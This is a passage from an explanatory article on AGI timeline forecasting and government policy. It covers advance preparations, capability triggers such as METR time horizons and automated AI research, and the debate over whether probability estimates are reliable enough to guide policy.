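- Support for research, training and infrastructure should continue whatever the forecasts say, because stopping and starting is costly.
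- Help for workers can respond to actual job losses and wage changes, but governments need to set up the programmes and find the money years in advance.

Under the shortest timelines, many of these preparations would still come too late. Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should begin now and prioritize whatever they can finish quickly.

### Triggers for changing course

Governments could also decide in advance which developments would make them reconsider their plans. Sarma and colleagues suggest dropping the assumption that AGI is far away if AI can either complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own or substantially automate more than half of AI research.

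The software trigger may be close. Two working weeks are about 80 hours, five times the 16-hour time horizon that METR reported for Claude Mythos Preview. If the time horizon keeps doubling at a rate within the measured range, AI would reach 80 hours at a 50% success rate between October 2026 and the summer of 2027. But METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so AI could pass the trigger before anyone could show that it had. A government that wants to use this trigger needs to fund longer tests first.

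The research trigger has a different problem. The best evidence of how much AI research is automated is in AI companies' private records, and the companies have reasons to exaggerate or conceal the amount. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the companies should agree on a standard way to measure it and share the results with regulators or independent evaluators.

Indicators also go out of date quickly. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath among the tests on which AI was still well below expert level, but by September the best models had saturated its hardest tier. Their report warns that yearly assessments would be too slow if AI changes the world in the late 2020s.

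It also warns against letting triggers set off a policy automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and scored near the maximum on difficult tests without causing any dramatic change in policy. People argue about what each result means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. That is a fair reason not to fix the response in advance, but a trigger that commits nobody to anything is easy to ignore. A government could instead commit to a public review within, say, 60 days of a trigger, and leave the decision to the reviewers.

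### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They say a trustworthy probability has to come from the frequency of similar past events or from a well-tested theory, and neither exists for extinction by AI. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and expressing that judgement as a number makes it look more exact than it is. They also think governments that restrict what people may do owe them a better justification than a disputed guess.

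Dates for AGI have somewhat better support, because forecasters can use measured trends in computing power and compare AGI with other ambitious technologies, though the comparisons are weak and the trends may not lead to AGI. Still, Sarma and colleagues partly agree with the objection. They rate computing trends and investment as robust signals, but give specific AGI dates their lowest rating because there is no track record and the results depend heavily on the inputs.

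One reply is that a government can't avoid judging the probability. If it pays for a ten-year retraining programme and has no plan for AGI by 2030, it is treating early arrival as too unlikely to matter. Stating a probability lets other people challenge that assumption. The calculation with the $1 billion measure also suggests that a decision may need only a very rough estimate. Someone who can't tell whether the chance is 10% or 40% still knows that it is above 5%.

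Another reply is Sarma and colleagues' comparison with defence planning. Such plans don't depend on a precise number, so anyone who uses this reply concedes much of what Narayanan and Kapoor want. But planners can't prepare for every imaginable disaster, and they still need a rough judgement of probability to decide which ones are plausible.

The objection is most persuasive when a policy is costly, hard to reverse and justified only by one forecaster's date. Banning a whole line of research because AGI is supposedly 60% likely by 2030 would require much better evidence than current forecasts provide. Much less evidence is needed to justify testing dangerous systems before release or preparing an emergency plan.

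Even a reliable probability might not help a policymaker choose. Sarma and colleagues point out that someone who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as when AGI would arrive with and without a new law. The answers would be more useful but harder to check. In the competition that Moore and colleagues studied, 72 of the 344 questions were conditional, and the researchers could score only the forecasts for the condition that came about. Forecasters of AGI would face the same limit, because nobody would see what would have happened under the policy the government rejected.
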